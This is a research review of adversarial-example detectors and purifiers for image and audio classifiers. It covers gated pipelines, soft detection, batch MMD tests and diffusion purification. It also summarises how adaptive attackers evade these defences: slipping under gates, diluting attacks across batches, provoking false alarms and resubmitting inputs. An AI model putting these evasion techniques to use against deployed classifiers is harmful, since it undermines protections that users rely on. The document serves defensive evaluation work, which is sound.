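The detector's confidence can't be used as p without adjustment. Designers often train a detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, so its estimates apply to that mixture. If such a detector gives an input a 90% chance of being an attack and its estimates are accurate, the odds that it is one are 9 to 1. When only 1% of real inputs are attacks, those odds become 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%, so the right choice for this input is light treatment rather than strong.

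### Scaling the correction to the detector's confidence

*DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023) compared a hard decision with a graded one. Its recovery step converts the image into frequencies, where low frequencies carry the broad shapes and high ones the fine detail, and keeps only those within a certain radius. A small radius removes most of the perturbation but may leave too little detail to recognise the object.

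The system chooses the radius separately for each image, balancing the filtered image's similarity to the original against signs that the perturbation still determines the label. In practice, it usually selects the mildest filter that changes the classifier's label. This is sensible for an attacked image, but it introduces an error when the image is clean and already correctly labelled, much as the re-attack rectifier does.

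With hard detection, every flagged image receives this filter. With soft detection, the minimum radius is the image's width times the detector's estimated probability that the image is clean. The system uses whichever radius is larger. For an image 32 pixels wide, an estimate of 0.9 sets the minimum at about 28, which hardly changes the picture. An estimate of 0.1 sets it at about 3, which allows very heavy filtering.

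The table shows accuracy on clean and attacked images. CUB is a set of bird photographs, and AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks. Without a defence, every attack succeeded. The last column, calculated for this report from these figures, shows the share of attacked images above which each version is more accurate than no defence.

| Images and attack | Clean, no defence | Hard: clean, attacked | Soft: clean, attacked | Break-even: hard, soft |
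|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 93.4% | 89.6%, 35.3% | 91.4%, 33.6% | 9.7%, 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 93.4% | 92.6%, 32.6% | 92.9%, 33.6% | 2.3%, 1.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD | 70.3% | 65.7%, 32.3% | 68.0%, 32.6% | 12.6%, 6.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack | 70.3% | 61.6%, 35.7% | 67.0%, 36.5% | 19.7%, 8.5% |
| CUB, PGD | 75.3% | 63.1%, 30.6% | 71.0%, 28.9% | 28.6%, 13.1% |
| CUB, AutoAttack | 75.3% | 67.2%, 33.4% | 73.3%, 32.8% | 19.6%, 5.8% |

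Soft detection raised clean accuracy in all six tests, by up to 7.9 points. Accuracy on attacked images fell by up to 1.8 points in three tests and rose slightly in the other three. The break-even attack share dropped by about half or more in nearly every test, but stayed above 5% in all but one.

The gain on CUB under PGD was large because false alarms had greatly reduced clean accuracy there. The detector flagged 16% of clean images. If hard detection made every correct prediction on those images wrong, clean accuracy would fall by about 12 points; the actual drop was 12.3 points. Soft detection avoided nearly two thirds of that loss.

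It could probably avoid more if the confidence reflected a realistic attack share. Suppose the detector's estimates are accurate for an even mix of clean and attacked images, and it gives an image a 0.1 probability of being clean. If 1% of images are attacked, the true probability is about 0.92, and the minimum radius should be 29 instead of 3.

The detector's training makes such a correction harder. The detector adapts to unlabelled images from the test set, and one of its training goals pushes its average output towards half clean and half attacked. Nayak and colleagues tried test sets with twice as many attacked images as clean ones and the reverse. In three of four comparisons, the false positive rate was higher when most images were clean, and on CIFAR-10 with PGD it rose from 0.3% to 7.9%. They call the effect on the defence not overly detrimental, but at least a third of the images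 in these test sets were attacked, which is far more than one in a hundred.

### Using a light purification as a probe

Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification (DGAP) uses one diffusion model at two strengths, a weak one to find attacks and a strong one to remove them. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, designed it to protect classifiers that distinguish genuine speech from computer-generated speech. The attacker starts with a fake recording that the classifier would recognise and perturbs it until the classifier accepts it as genuine. DGAP handles each recording in three stages:

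1. **Probe.** It turns the recording into a spectrogram, an image of the loudness of each frequency over time. The diffusion model adds a little noise to this image and removes it again. DGAP then measures how far the classifier's score for "genuine" has fallen.
2. **Gate.** It compares this fall with the threshold μ + γσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for clean recordings. The multiplier γ determines how strict the gate is.
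3. **Purify.** If the fall exceeds the threshold, DGAP purifies the original recording again with much more noise and gives the result to the classifier. Otherwise the classifier judges the untouched recording.

The running times imply that the probe uses 40 or 60 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise levels, while the strong purification uses 160 to 300. Purifying every recording that strongly would erase some of the faint traces that identify fake speech.

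The next table compares the equal error rates of DGAP and DiffPure, which purifies every recording at one fixed strength. Kayhan and Yan used the same diffusion model for both methods. The rows for attacked recordings show averages over three attacks.

| Classifier | Recordings | No defence | DiffPure | DGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Clean | 1.2% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| AASIST | Attacked | 52.6% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
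| RawGAT-ST | Clean | 1.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| RawGAT-ST | Attacked | 22.7% | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Res-TSSDNet | Clean | 2.2% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Res-TSSDNet | Attacked | 48.7% | 25.2% | 18.8% |

On clean recordings, DGAP's error stayed within one point of the undefended error for all three classifiers. DGAP also had a lower combined error than each of the nine other defences in the study, including WavePurifier, a second fixed-strength purifier.

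For the three classifiers, the gate flagged 93.0%, 94.4% and 90.0% of attacked recordings and 5.1%, 2.1% and 23.9% of clean ones. Flagging 23.9% of clean recordings raised Res-TSSDNet's clean error by only 0.7 points. The strong setting for that classifier was fairly mild, at 160 noise levels, and in a separate test it did no more harm to clean recordings than DiffPure's preferred setting of 120.

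A further experiment applied the strong setting to every recording. For AASIST under one of the PGD attacks, this gave an error of 24.4%, compared with 9.3% when the gate restricted the same treatment to flagged recordings. Treating fewer recordings probably reduced the error because the "attacked" test also contains genuine, unaltered speech, which strong purification makes harder to recognise as genuine.

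The mean and spread in the gate's threshold come from clean recordings alone, but Kayhan and Yan chose γ and both noise levels using the same three attacks as in the final test. They minimised the sum of the clean and attacked error rates, weighted equally, which is roughly appropriate when half of all recordings are attacks. If attacks make up a smaller share q, the attacked error rate should have a weight of about q/(1 − q) relative to the clean one, which would favour a stricter gate.

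The gate also saves time on clean recordings. With AASIST, a clean recording takes about 8 seconds on average and an attacked one takes 45, while DiffPure at the preferred setting would take about 24 seconds for either. Even 8 seconds is too slow for many live uses, since every recording has to go through the probe.

### What happens when the attacker targets the gate

Kayhan and Yan also attacked the whole of DGAP, including the gate. The share of attacked recordings flagged by the gate fell to 33.3% for AASIST and 34.2% for RawGAT-ST. Most of the attacks scored just below the threshold, so they avoided the strong purification. A single threshold depends on higher scores reliably indicating higher likelihood ratios, and under this attack they no longer did.

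| Defence | AASIST: clean, attacked | RawGAT-ST: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0%, 64.2% | 0.8%, 23.3% |
| Quantization | 3.3%, 16.7% | 0.8%, 20.0% |
| DiffPure | 2.5%, 26.7% | 4.2%, 14.2% |
| DGAP | 0.0%, 25.0% | 0.8%, 13.3% |

For AASIST, quantization, which rounds the sound values, did much better under attack than either diffusion method. DGAP had the lowest combined error for RawGAT-ST, mainly because it did less harm to clean recordings. The test used 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, so the difference between DGAP and DiffPure on attacked RawGAT-ST recordings is about one fake and one genuine recording. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that an attacker with more computing time might do better.

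### Setting the noise for each input

A system can also vary the strength continuously, without any gate. Too much noise in diffusion purification can change what the picture shows. *NADD* (2026) calls this a purification error and illustrates it with data that cluster around 1 and −1. If a point near 1 receives a lot of noise, denoising may move it to −1 instead of back to 1. In a real-image example from *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a dog came out as a frog at the usual noise level of 100 but correctly as a dog at 60.

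Their method, SSNI, estimates how far each image lies from ordinary clean images. A network trained for diffusion calculates the direction in which to change an image to make it more typical, and how steeply its likelihood rises in that direction. This steepness, the score norm, tends to be larger for attacked images and grows with the size of the perturbation. Leaving out a small adjustable constant, the main version of SSNI sets the noise level to

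t(x) = t* / (1 + exp[−(n(x) − n₀)/20])

where t* is the usual fixed level, n(x) is the image's score norm averaged over several noise levels, and n₀ is the average for 5,000 clean images. If t* is 100, an image with an average clean norm gets a noise level of 50. An image 40 units above that average gets 88, and one 40 units below gets 12.

Sun and colleagues added SSNI to three existing purifiers and tested them on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew the whole defence.

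| Purifier | Clean: fixed, per image | Attacked: fixed, per image |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.7%, 93.3% | 48.0%, 48.6% |
| GDMP | 92.5%, 94.1% | 36.7%, 41.0% |
| GNS | 90.1%, 93.6% | 56.1%, 56.5% |

Clean accuracy improved by 1.6 to 3.6 points. On attacked images, only GDMP's gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The improvement therefore comes mostly from treating clean images more gently, as with DAD++ and DGAP.

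Unlike DGAP, SSNI still adds about half the usual noise to an average clean image. This limits how much clean accuracy it can preserve, but it also means that an adversarial image is still treated even if its score imitates a clean image's. A designer could give DGAP a similar safeguard by passing the probe's lightly purified recording to the classifier when the gate doesn't open, though this would lower clean accuracy somewhat.

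Other methods use different signals to adjust the treatment. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) adds noise in small steps and uses the similarity of the model's internal representations to decide when to stop and denoise. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026), which aims to protect image generators, repeats its purification until a measure of the remaining disturbance falls below a threshold, so clean images need few rounds. *MANI-Pure* (2025) also varies the noise within an image, concentrating it in the faint, high-frequency components where perturbations tend to lie.

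Estimating the right strength takes extra time. SSNI lengthened DiffPure's running time from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds per ImageNet image. The ImageNet increase is 60% for every image, clean or attacked, although Sun and colleagues describe the overhead as lightweight.

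## Detecting attacks in batches instead of one input at a time

A detector can also judge a whole batch of inputs at once. A difference too small to be conclusive for one image can become clear evidence across a hundred, just as it takes many rolls to tell that a die is loaded. The drawback is that all hundred images then get the same treatment, including any that were not attacked.

*One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a gated pipeline that works this way and, unlike MagNet, discards no inputs. The pipeline is called DAD in the published paper and DDAD in an earlier preprint, which contains the detailed results.

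### Measuring how far apart two batches are

The detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far two sets of samples differ. MMD needs a kernel, a function k that gives similar images a high value and dissimilar ones a low value. If X and X′ are images from one set and Z and Z′ are images from the other, then

MMD² = average k(X, X′) + average k(Z, Z′) − 2 × average k(X, Z)

Suppose clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other. Two clean batches then give 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. If the images in an attacked batch have an average similarity of 0.7 to each other but only 0.5 to clean images, comparing that batch with a clean one gives 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3.

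The choice of kernel matters a lot. Earlier studies had found that MMD tests failed to notice adversarial attacks. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) blamed the way those studies had applied the test, and got it to work with a kernel that compares the classifier's internal features. DAD's kernel combines this kind of comparison with a simpler one between the images themselves. Zhang and colleagues tune it on clean and attacked images to separate the two as reliably as possible. The system then works as follows:

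1. It keeps a reference batch of clean images that played no part in training.
2. It collects 100 incoming images and calculates their MMD from the reference batch.
3. If the result is below a threshold, the classifier labels all 100 images as they are.
4. Otherwise, a denoiser treats all 100 and the classifier labels the results.

MMD also helps train the denoiser, which learns to produce images that are close to clean ones by this measure and that the classifier labels correctly.

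### What the bound implies for an attacker

Zhang and colleagues justify the design with a theorem about classifiers that have two labels:

error rate on attacked images ≤ error rate on clean images + d₁

Here d₁ is the L1 distance between the clean and attacked distributions. It is twice the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one set of images, so it ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 2 when they don't overlap.

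The proof assumes that an attack never changes an image's true label. Whether the classifier is wrong about an image then doesn't depend on which distribution the image came from, so the error rate can rise only if the attack makes the misclassified images more common. That rise is at most half of d₁, so the published bound is looser than it needs to be.

An attacker gains nothing if the attack images follow exactly the same distribution as clean ones. To raise the error rate from 5% to 60%, the attack has to create a distance of at least 1.1 between the two distributions, twice what the published bound requires. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this conflict between fooling the classifier and avoiding the detector helps explain why batch detectors resist adaptive attacks.

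But the detector measures MMD, not d₁, using one particular kernel and 100 images, and an attack can have a large d₁ and a small MMD. If clean images lie on a thin surface and attacked images lie just off it, as Meng and Chen assume, the distributions don't overlap and d₁ is 2 no matter how small the perturbation is. The bound then allows an error rate of 100%, while the MMD could be close to zero.

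*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can easily suppress a single statistic. One statistic in the paper compares how widely the classifier's features are spread in the two batches. It flagged every batch of ten ordinary attacked images, but only 18.6% of batches when the attacker also tried to keep the statistic low.

The bound also covers only the average error over a distribution. If 10% of the images in a batch are attacked, the distance from the clean distribution is a tenth of what it would be if all of them were, but the attacks can still succeed at the same rate.

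### Results when a batch is all clean or all attacked

In the main tests, every batch contained either only clean inputs or only attacked ones. The table compares DAD with the two other methods that did best under attack: a classifier trained on adversarial examples and a purifier with no detector. The CIFAR-10 tests used a WideResNet-28-10 network.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255: clean, attacked | ImageNet, limit 4/255: clean, attacked |
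|---|---|---|
| DAD | 94.16%, 67.53% | 78.61%, 53.85% |
| Best adversarial training | 87.51%, 63.38% | 64.02%, 34.96% |
| Best purifier | 90.16%, 55.82% | 70.74%, 42.15% |

These are big gains, but the attack on DAD may have been too weak. In the preprint's algorithm, the attacker raises both the classifier's error and the detector's score, but an attacker trying to avoid detection would lower the detector's score. Unless the formula is a misprint, the attack made its images easier to detect.

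An ablation on CIFAR-10 isolates what the detector adds:

| Arrangement | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise every batch | 85.07% | 71.76% |
| Denoise flagged batches only | 94.16% | 67.53% |

The gate raises accuracy by 9.1 points on clean images and lowers it by 4.2 on attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy as long as attacks make up less than about 68% of batches. If missed batches caused the whole loss under attack, the detector must have missed about 6% of attacked batches. That seems unlikely, because lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 didn't improve accuracy under attack. The attack on the gated system may instead have been stronger.

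Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the same at every threshold from 0.05 to 1, so the detector probably flagged no clean batches at all. On ImageNet, the threshold has to be much more exact:

| Threshold on ImageNet | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 to 0.015 | 76.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.020 to 0.025 | 78.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.030 to 0.050 | 78.61% | 0.46% |

The sudden collapse implies that nearly all attacked batches scored between 0.025 and 0.030. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02, so an attacker who cut the score by a third would get every batch past the detector, and accuracy would fall to nearly zero. A smaller perturbation might be enough to do this, since the score falls as attacked images get closer to clean ones.

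### One decision for 100 images

Suppose a batch contains 90 clean images and 10 attacked ones. The next table estimates how many of these images DAD would label correctly, using the ablation accuracies and assuming that every attack fools the classifier if the batch passes the detector.

| Treatment | Clean images right | Attacked images right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the whole batch | 84.7 | 0 | 84.7 |
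| Denoise the whole batch | 76.6 | 7.2 | 83.7 |
| Denoise only the 10 attacked images | 84.7 | 7.2 | 91.9 |

No batch threshold can exceed 84.7% accuracy here, because the only choices are to denoise the whole batch or leave it alone, and both misclassify many images. The hypothetical detector from earlier, which flags 5% of clean images and misses 10% of attacks, would reach about 90.8% by judging each image separately. Denoising the whole batch is better than leaving it alone only when attacks make up more than about 11% of it.

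Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on mixed batches. The last two columns below are estimates made in the same way as before.

| Share of batch attacked | Measured accuracy | If every batch passes | If every batch is denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.2% | 84.7% | 83.7% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| 30% | 81.8% | 65.9% | 81.1% |
| 50% | 77.8% | 47.1% | 78.4% |
| 100% | 67.5% | 0% | 71.8% |

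They attribute the early fall in accuracy, from above 90% to about 80%, to the detector passing mixed batches as clean. From 30% onwards, the detector flags these batches, and accuracy declines slowly to just under 70% as the denoiser treats whole batches. The measurements from 30% to 50% fit this explanation well.

The figures for 10% and 20%, however, are higher than either decision should allow. For a batch that passed to reach 91.2%, the undefended classifier would have to label about 65% of the attacked images correctly. The most likely reason is that the attack targeted the denoiser, so it did less damage to a classifier working on the original images. An attacker who expected the batch to pass would target the classifier. Accuracy could then drop to 84.7%, slightly below the 86.7% that the best purifier would get on the same mixture.

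Flagging every batch that contains an attack would often lower overall accuracy. If 1% of images are attacks and they arrive at random, 63% of batches of 100 contain at least one. A detector that flagged exactly those batches would send most clean images to the denoiser. Overall accuracy would be about 88%, compared with 93% with no defence.

Judging images in batches also makes the number of errors less predictable. At a false positive rate of 5%, a system denoises an average of 500 out of 10,000 clean images, whether it judges them singly or in batches. If it judged each image independently, the number would usually be between 455 and 545, but with batches of 100 it could easily range from 100 to 1,000.

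The same problem affects testing, because 10,000 test images provide only 100 batch decisions. A detector that raises no false alarms in 100 clean batches could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 3%. Estimating f precisely therefore requires far more clean images than it does for a detector that works on one image at a time.

### Small batches and waiting

Zhang and colleagues found that DAD's accuracy on clean images was stable only with batches of about 100 or more. If images arrive singly, they suggest holding them in a queue until there are enough. A service that receives 1,000 images a second fills a batch of 100 in a tenth of a second, but at one image a minute, the first image in the batch waits 99 minutes. Processing a CIFAR-10 batch takes only about a third of a second on one graphics card.

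A car can't wait for another 99 road signs before deciding whether to stop, so batches make more sense for cleaning a dataset before training, when all the images are already available. Zhang and colleagues also propose this use.

Smaller batches would reduce the wait but weaken the test. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, an MMD test caught 91% of fully attacked batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They argue that MMD mainly detects a shift in the features' average position, while attacks also change how the features are distributed around that average.

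Their test, USAD, combines the spread statistic with a measure of how each image's features vary when random noise is added to the image. The features of attacked images tend to vary differently because these images are often near a decision boundary. To set the threshold, USAD pools the reference and test images, repeatedly shuffles them into two random groups, and finds the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. With batches of ten CIFAR-10 images and perturbations limited to 4/255, it caught every fully attacked batch, compared with 29% for the MMD test. When the attacker also targeted USAD, it still caught 82% of batches of ten and nearly all batches of 20.

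The frames of a video can also form a batch, which avoids mixing different users' inputs. In a small test on 65 clips, Zhou and colleagues caught 81.5% of attacked clips using 40 frames from each, with no false alarms.

The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if clean inputs resemble the reference batch. CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of unaltered photographs in the same ten classes, triggered USAD's two component tests in 7.8% and 9.8% of batches. Zhou and colleagues could reduce these false alarms to 1% with a higher threshold and still catch over 99% of fully attacked batches. But a larger change, such as a new camera or a user who uploads 100 pictures of the same dog, could set off an alarm on batch after batch.

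### Spreading attacks thinly

An attacker who controls the mix of images in a batch can hide attacks among clean ones. The table shows how often two tests flagged CIFAR-10 batches at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A rate of about 5% is no better than chance.

| Share of batch attacked | MMD test, 100 images | USAD, 100 images | USAD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 83.9% | 96.1% |
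| 5% | 6.7% | 27.3% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 2.2% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 6.7% |

An attacker can easily send 49 clean images with every attack, which makes even USAD nearly useless. Larger test batches help little because the reference batch stayed at 100 images. With n reference images and k test images, the effective sample size is nk/(n + k), which cannot exceed n. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the share of attacks requires about four times the effective sample size. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% therefore requires 100 times the effective sample size, or about 10,000 images in each batch instead of 100.

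An attacker can also trigger the detector on purpose. If one user fills 30 of the 100 places in a shared batch with obvious attacks, DAD will probably denoise the other 70 images too. At the accuracies above, the other users would get about six fewer correct answers.

Zhou and colleagues see USAD as a monitor that triggers closer inspection, not as a replacement for detectors that judge single inputs. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 5 of 100 batches contain 10 attacks each and the other 95 are clean. The next table combines USAD's results with the invented single-image detector and DAD's denoiser, assuming their errors are independent and every untreated attack succeeds.

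| System | Attacked images denoised | Clean images denoised | Change in correct answers per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-image detector alone | 45 | 498 | −13 |
| Batch detector alone | 42 | 853 | −47 |
| Single-image detector on flagged batches only | 38 | 43 | +23 |

At this attack share, either detector alone would do worse than no defence, but the two together would do better, because the batch alarm removes over 90% of the single-image detector's false alarms and loses only about a sixth of the attacks that detector catches. The combination helps only when attacks arrive in bursts. If the attacker spread the same 50 attacks evenly over all 100 batches, the batch alarm would miss nearly all of them, and the combined system would be about as accurate as no defence.

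## Testing against an attacker who knows both parts

The false positive rate f and the miss rate m describe how a detector handles one collection of inputs. If a tester makes the attacks first and then runs the detector on them, m is the share that gets through. An attacker who has seen the defence can search for attacks that the detector misses. Suppose a detector catches 99.9% of the altered versions of a picture and its misses are scattered at random. An attacker who privately checks 5,000 versions has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that passes, and only needs to submit that one.

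The false positive rate can change too, because an attacker can alter a harmless picture just enough to set off the alarm.

### Two routes to a wrong answer

In a gated pipeline, an attacker can make the classifier mislabel a picture without triggering the detector, or let the detector flag the picture and make the recovery step produce a wrong label. The pipeline's worst-case accuracy is the share of pictures on which neither attack works. This share can't exceed accuracy on clean inputs, because the attacker may also submit a picture unchanged.

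The table covers ten invented pictures. The second column gives the result of a fixed attack that ignores the defence, and the next two show what an attacker who knows the defence could achieve within the same size limit.

| Picture | Fixed attack | Can a wrong label pass the detector? | Can a flagged version defeat recovery? | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught, corrected | Yes | No | Wrong |
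| 2 | Caught, corrected | Yes | No | Wrong |
| 3 | Caught, corrected | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| 4 | Caught, corrected | No | Yes | Wrong |
| 5 | Caught, corrected | No | Yes | Wrong |
| 6 | Caught, corrected | No | No | Right |
| 7 | Caught, corrected | No | No | Right |
| 8 | Caught, corrected | No | No | Right |
| 9 | Caught, not corrected | No | Yes | Wrong |
| 10 | Missed | Yes | No | Wrong |

Of every ten pictures in the fixed attack, the detector misses one and recovery corrects eight of the other nine, so (1 − m)r is 80%. The worst-case accuracy is 30%. A tester who tried to defeat either the detector alone or recovery alone would report 60%.

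Multiplying those two results gives 36%, which is also wrong, because the two weaknesses may not be independent. If the first route works on a share e of pictures and the second on a share d, worst-case accuracy is between 1 − e − d (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − max(e, d). Here that range is 20% to 60%.

A stricter detector doesn't necessarily help, because it only sends more altered pictures to recovery. Even if it flagged every altered version of picture 1, the attacker would still win unless recovery handled all of them correctly.

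To calculate end-to-end accuracy against this attacker, a builder can replace the whole second bracket of the formula for E with the worst-case accuracy. The pipeline in the earlier invented example gets 94.5% of clean inputs right, and the classifier alone gets 95%. If the pipeline's worst-case accuracy were 30% and the attacker always beat the undefended classifier, the pipeline would break even with the classifier alone when about 1.6% of inputs were attacks. Against the fixed attacks in that example, the break-even share was 0.7%.

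### Provoked false alarms

The second route, as in the attack on PnP, is to trigger the detector on an image the classifier still labels correctly, so that the recovery step replaces the correct label with a wrong one. The re-attack rectifier would be an easy target because it changes the label of every image it receives. A test that includes only images that already fool the classifier will miss these cases.

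Recovery can greatly reduce accuracy on inputs it doesn't suit. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers for AI agents that read web pages and photographs. One purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, normally resizes each picture to 256 × 256 pixels, which can make small text unreadable. On questions about text in photographs, this version lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for a version that kept the original resolution. If a pipeline ran the resizing version only on flagged photographs, an attacker who could trigger the alarm at will could cause most of that loss.

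Provoked alarms can also waste computing time. DC's original procedure took 45.57 seconds per run to purify a web page, and the system combined the results of four runs. Purifying 1,000 flagged pages would take about 51 hours if one graphics card did the runs one after another. A shortened procedure took 1.05 seconds per run, which would reduce the total to about 70 minutes, with the same measured loss of clean accuracy.

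### The 2017 study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know that a detector existed. The second knew how the designers had trained it but had no access to the trained detector. The third had full knowledge of both the classifier and the trained detector.

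Even against the first attacker, six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers believed, mainly because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector, which uses the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images as attacks.

The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten detection methods. One method trained the classifier to give adversarial images an extra label. On MNIST, it detected 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it, but attacks designed to avoid the extra label always succeeded and needed changes only 10% larger on average.

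The hardest method to beat runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags an image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images, and it would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. They realised that the attack's objective was badly chosen, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times as large as without the defence but were still invisible.

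They also studied a recovery step that blurs every image by averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels. It corrected 80% of attacks that ignored the blur. When the attacker treated the blur as one more layer of the classifier, fooling it took no larger changes to the image than with no defence. So a recovery rate of 80% on fixed attacks can be almost useless for predicting recovery once the attacker knows the method.

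Another detector relied on the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always black. The attacks had slightly brightened some of the border pixels. This difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker on MNIST could avoid creating it by leaving the border unchanged.

### Breaking MagNet

Meng and Chen expected MagNet to generalise well to different attacks, but relied partly on keeping its trained autoencoders secret. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copies of its detectors and reformers, then made images that fooled the copies. Those images also fooled the real system 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The average change to an image was larger than for an undefended classifier, by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10.

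MagNet is harder to attack than a gated pipeline, at least when a refusal counts as a success for the defender, because the same image has to get past the detectors and still be misclassified after the reformer alters it.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a purifier that uses an image generator to rebuild images. Their attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the purifier increased that distance to 5.8. It also made faint lines added by the attack more visible.

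### Fooling the classifier and detector together

An attack on both parts has to produce an image that looks normal to the detector but gets the wrong label. Earlier researchers usually combined these two aims into a single weighted score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, found that this often uses too much of the allowed change on one aim and fails at the other. For example, an image might look extremely normal to the detector but still get the correct label. Their attack instead works on whichever aim it hasn't yet achieved, and a variant tries to avoid undoing progress on the other.

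The attack was tested on four detectors that nobody had broken before. The table shows the share of attacks that escaped detection and produced the wrong label the attacker chose, with each pixel changed by at most about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255. Where both versions of the attack were tried, the table gives the higher success rate.

| Detector | Success reported by its designers | Success at a 5% false positive rate | Success at a 50% false positive rate |
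|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | At most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis features | 3% | 99% | 54% |

With the more common limit of eight steps, the attack succeeded every time when the detectors were set to a 5% false positive rate. A perfect recovery step behind any of these detectors would not have helped, because it would never have received the attacks. Even if the detectors had been set to flag half of all clean images, they would have stopped only a minority of attacks at that limit.

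Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method to new defences without adapting it. Designers' own tests are often incomplete. For example, the adaptive test of Saliuitl never targeted the recovery loop. Detection fell sharply for DGAP and Falcon when the attacker took the detector into account, as it had earlier for the odds test.

### Retesting diffusion purifiers

Attacking a diffusion purifier requires a gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which can take more memory than a graphics card has. Many early tests used rough approximations of the gradient, which made some attacks fail. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, calculated the gradient directly where they could and otherwise used a shortened version of the purifier. The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They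 included DISCO, a different kind of purifier, for comparison.

| Purifier | With the earlier gradient method | With Lee and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

The choice of attack also mattered. AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy even with the better gradients. PGD lowered this to 46.8% when the attacker averaged over the purifier's random noise. For another defence, SODEF, accuracy was 49.3% under the new test, compared with 53.7% for the same classifier without the defence.

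Later studies mostly confirmed the lower figures. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% for DiffPure, down from the 71.3% in the original paper. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a way to compute exact gradients with less memory, and reports that randomized purifiers are especially vulnerable to attacks that use exact gradients. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that such attacks in effect target the diffusion model itself, which then turns the input into another adversarial image instead of a clean one.

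Their attack also makes smooth changes over larger areas, which are hard for a denoiser to separate from the picture's real content. In *TARO* (2026), a version of DiffPure scored 0.0% against it on CIFAR-10. That score isn't directly comparable with the results above, because the attack uses a measure of visual similarity instead of the usual pixel limit, and the test used only 64 images in each of three trials. A newer purifier did substantially better in the same test.

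Even if the detector in a gated pipeline flagged every altered image, the pipeline's worst-case accuracy would be no higher than the purifier's own, so these results limit what better detection can achieve.

### Attackers who try again

Most diffusion purifiers add fresh random noise each time, so the same image can get different labels on different attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once underestimates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit it. *FlowPure* therefore reports two scores for ten submissions of each image, the average accuracy and the share of images labeled correctly all ten times.

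FlowPure has a random version, which adds noise, and fixed versions, which learn to turn attacked images directly into clean ones. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, where the aware attacker uses DiffHammer.

| Purifier | Clean: average, all ten right | Unaware PGD: average, all ten right | Aware attacker: average, all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.0%, 73.7% | 89.1%, 72.3% | 40.6%, 17.7% |
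| FlowPure, random | 89.6%, 74.6% | 88.8%, 72.8% | 43.1%, 21.9% |
| FlowPure, fixed, trained on PGD | 96.0%, 96.0% | 92.2%, 92.2% | 1.2%, 1.2% |

The fixed version is the best of the three against an unaware attacker but almost useless against an aware one. The random version's 43.1% also falls by half when the attacker gets ten tries and needs only one to succeed.

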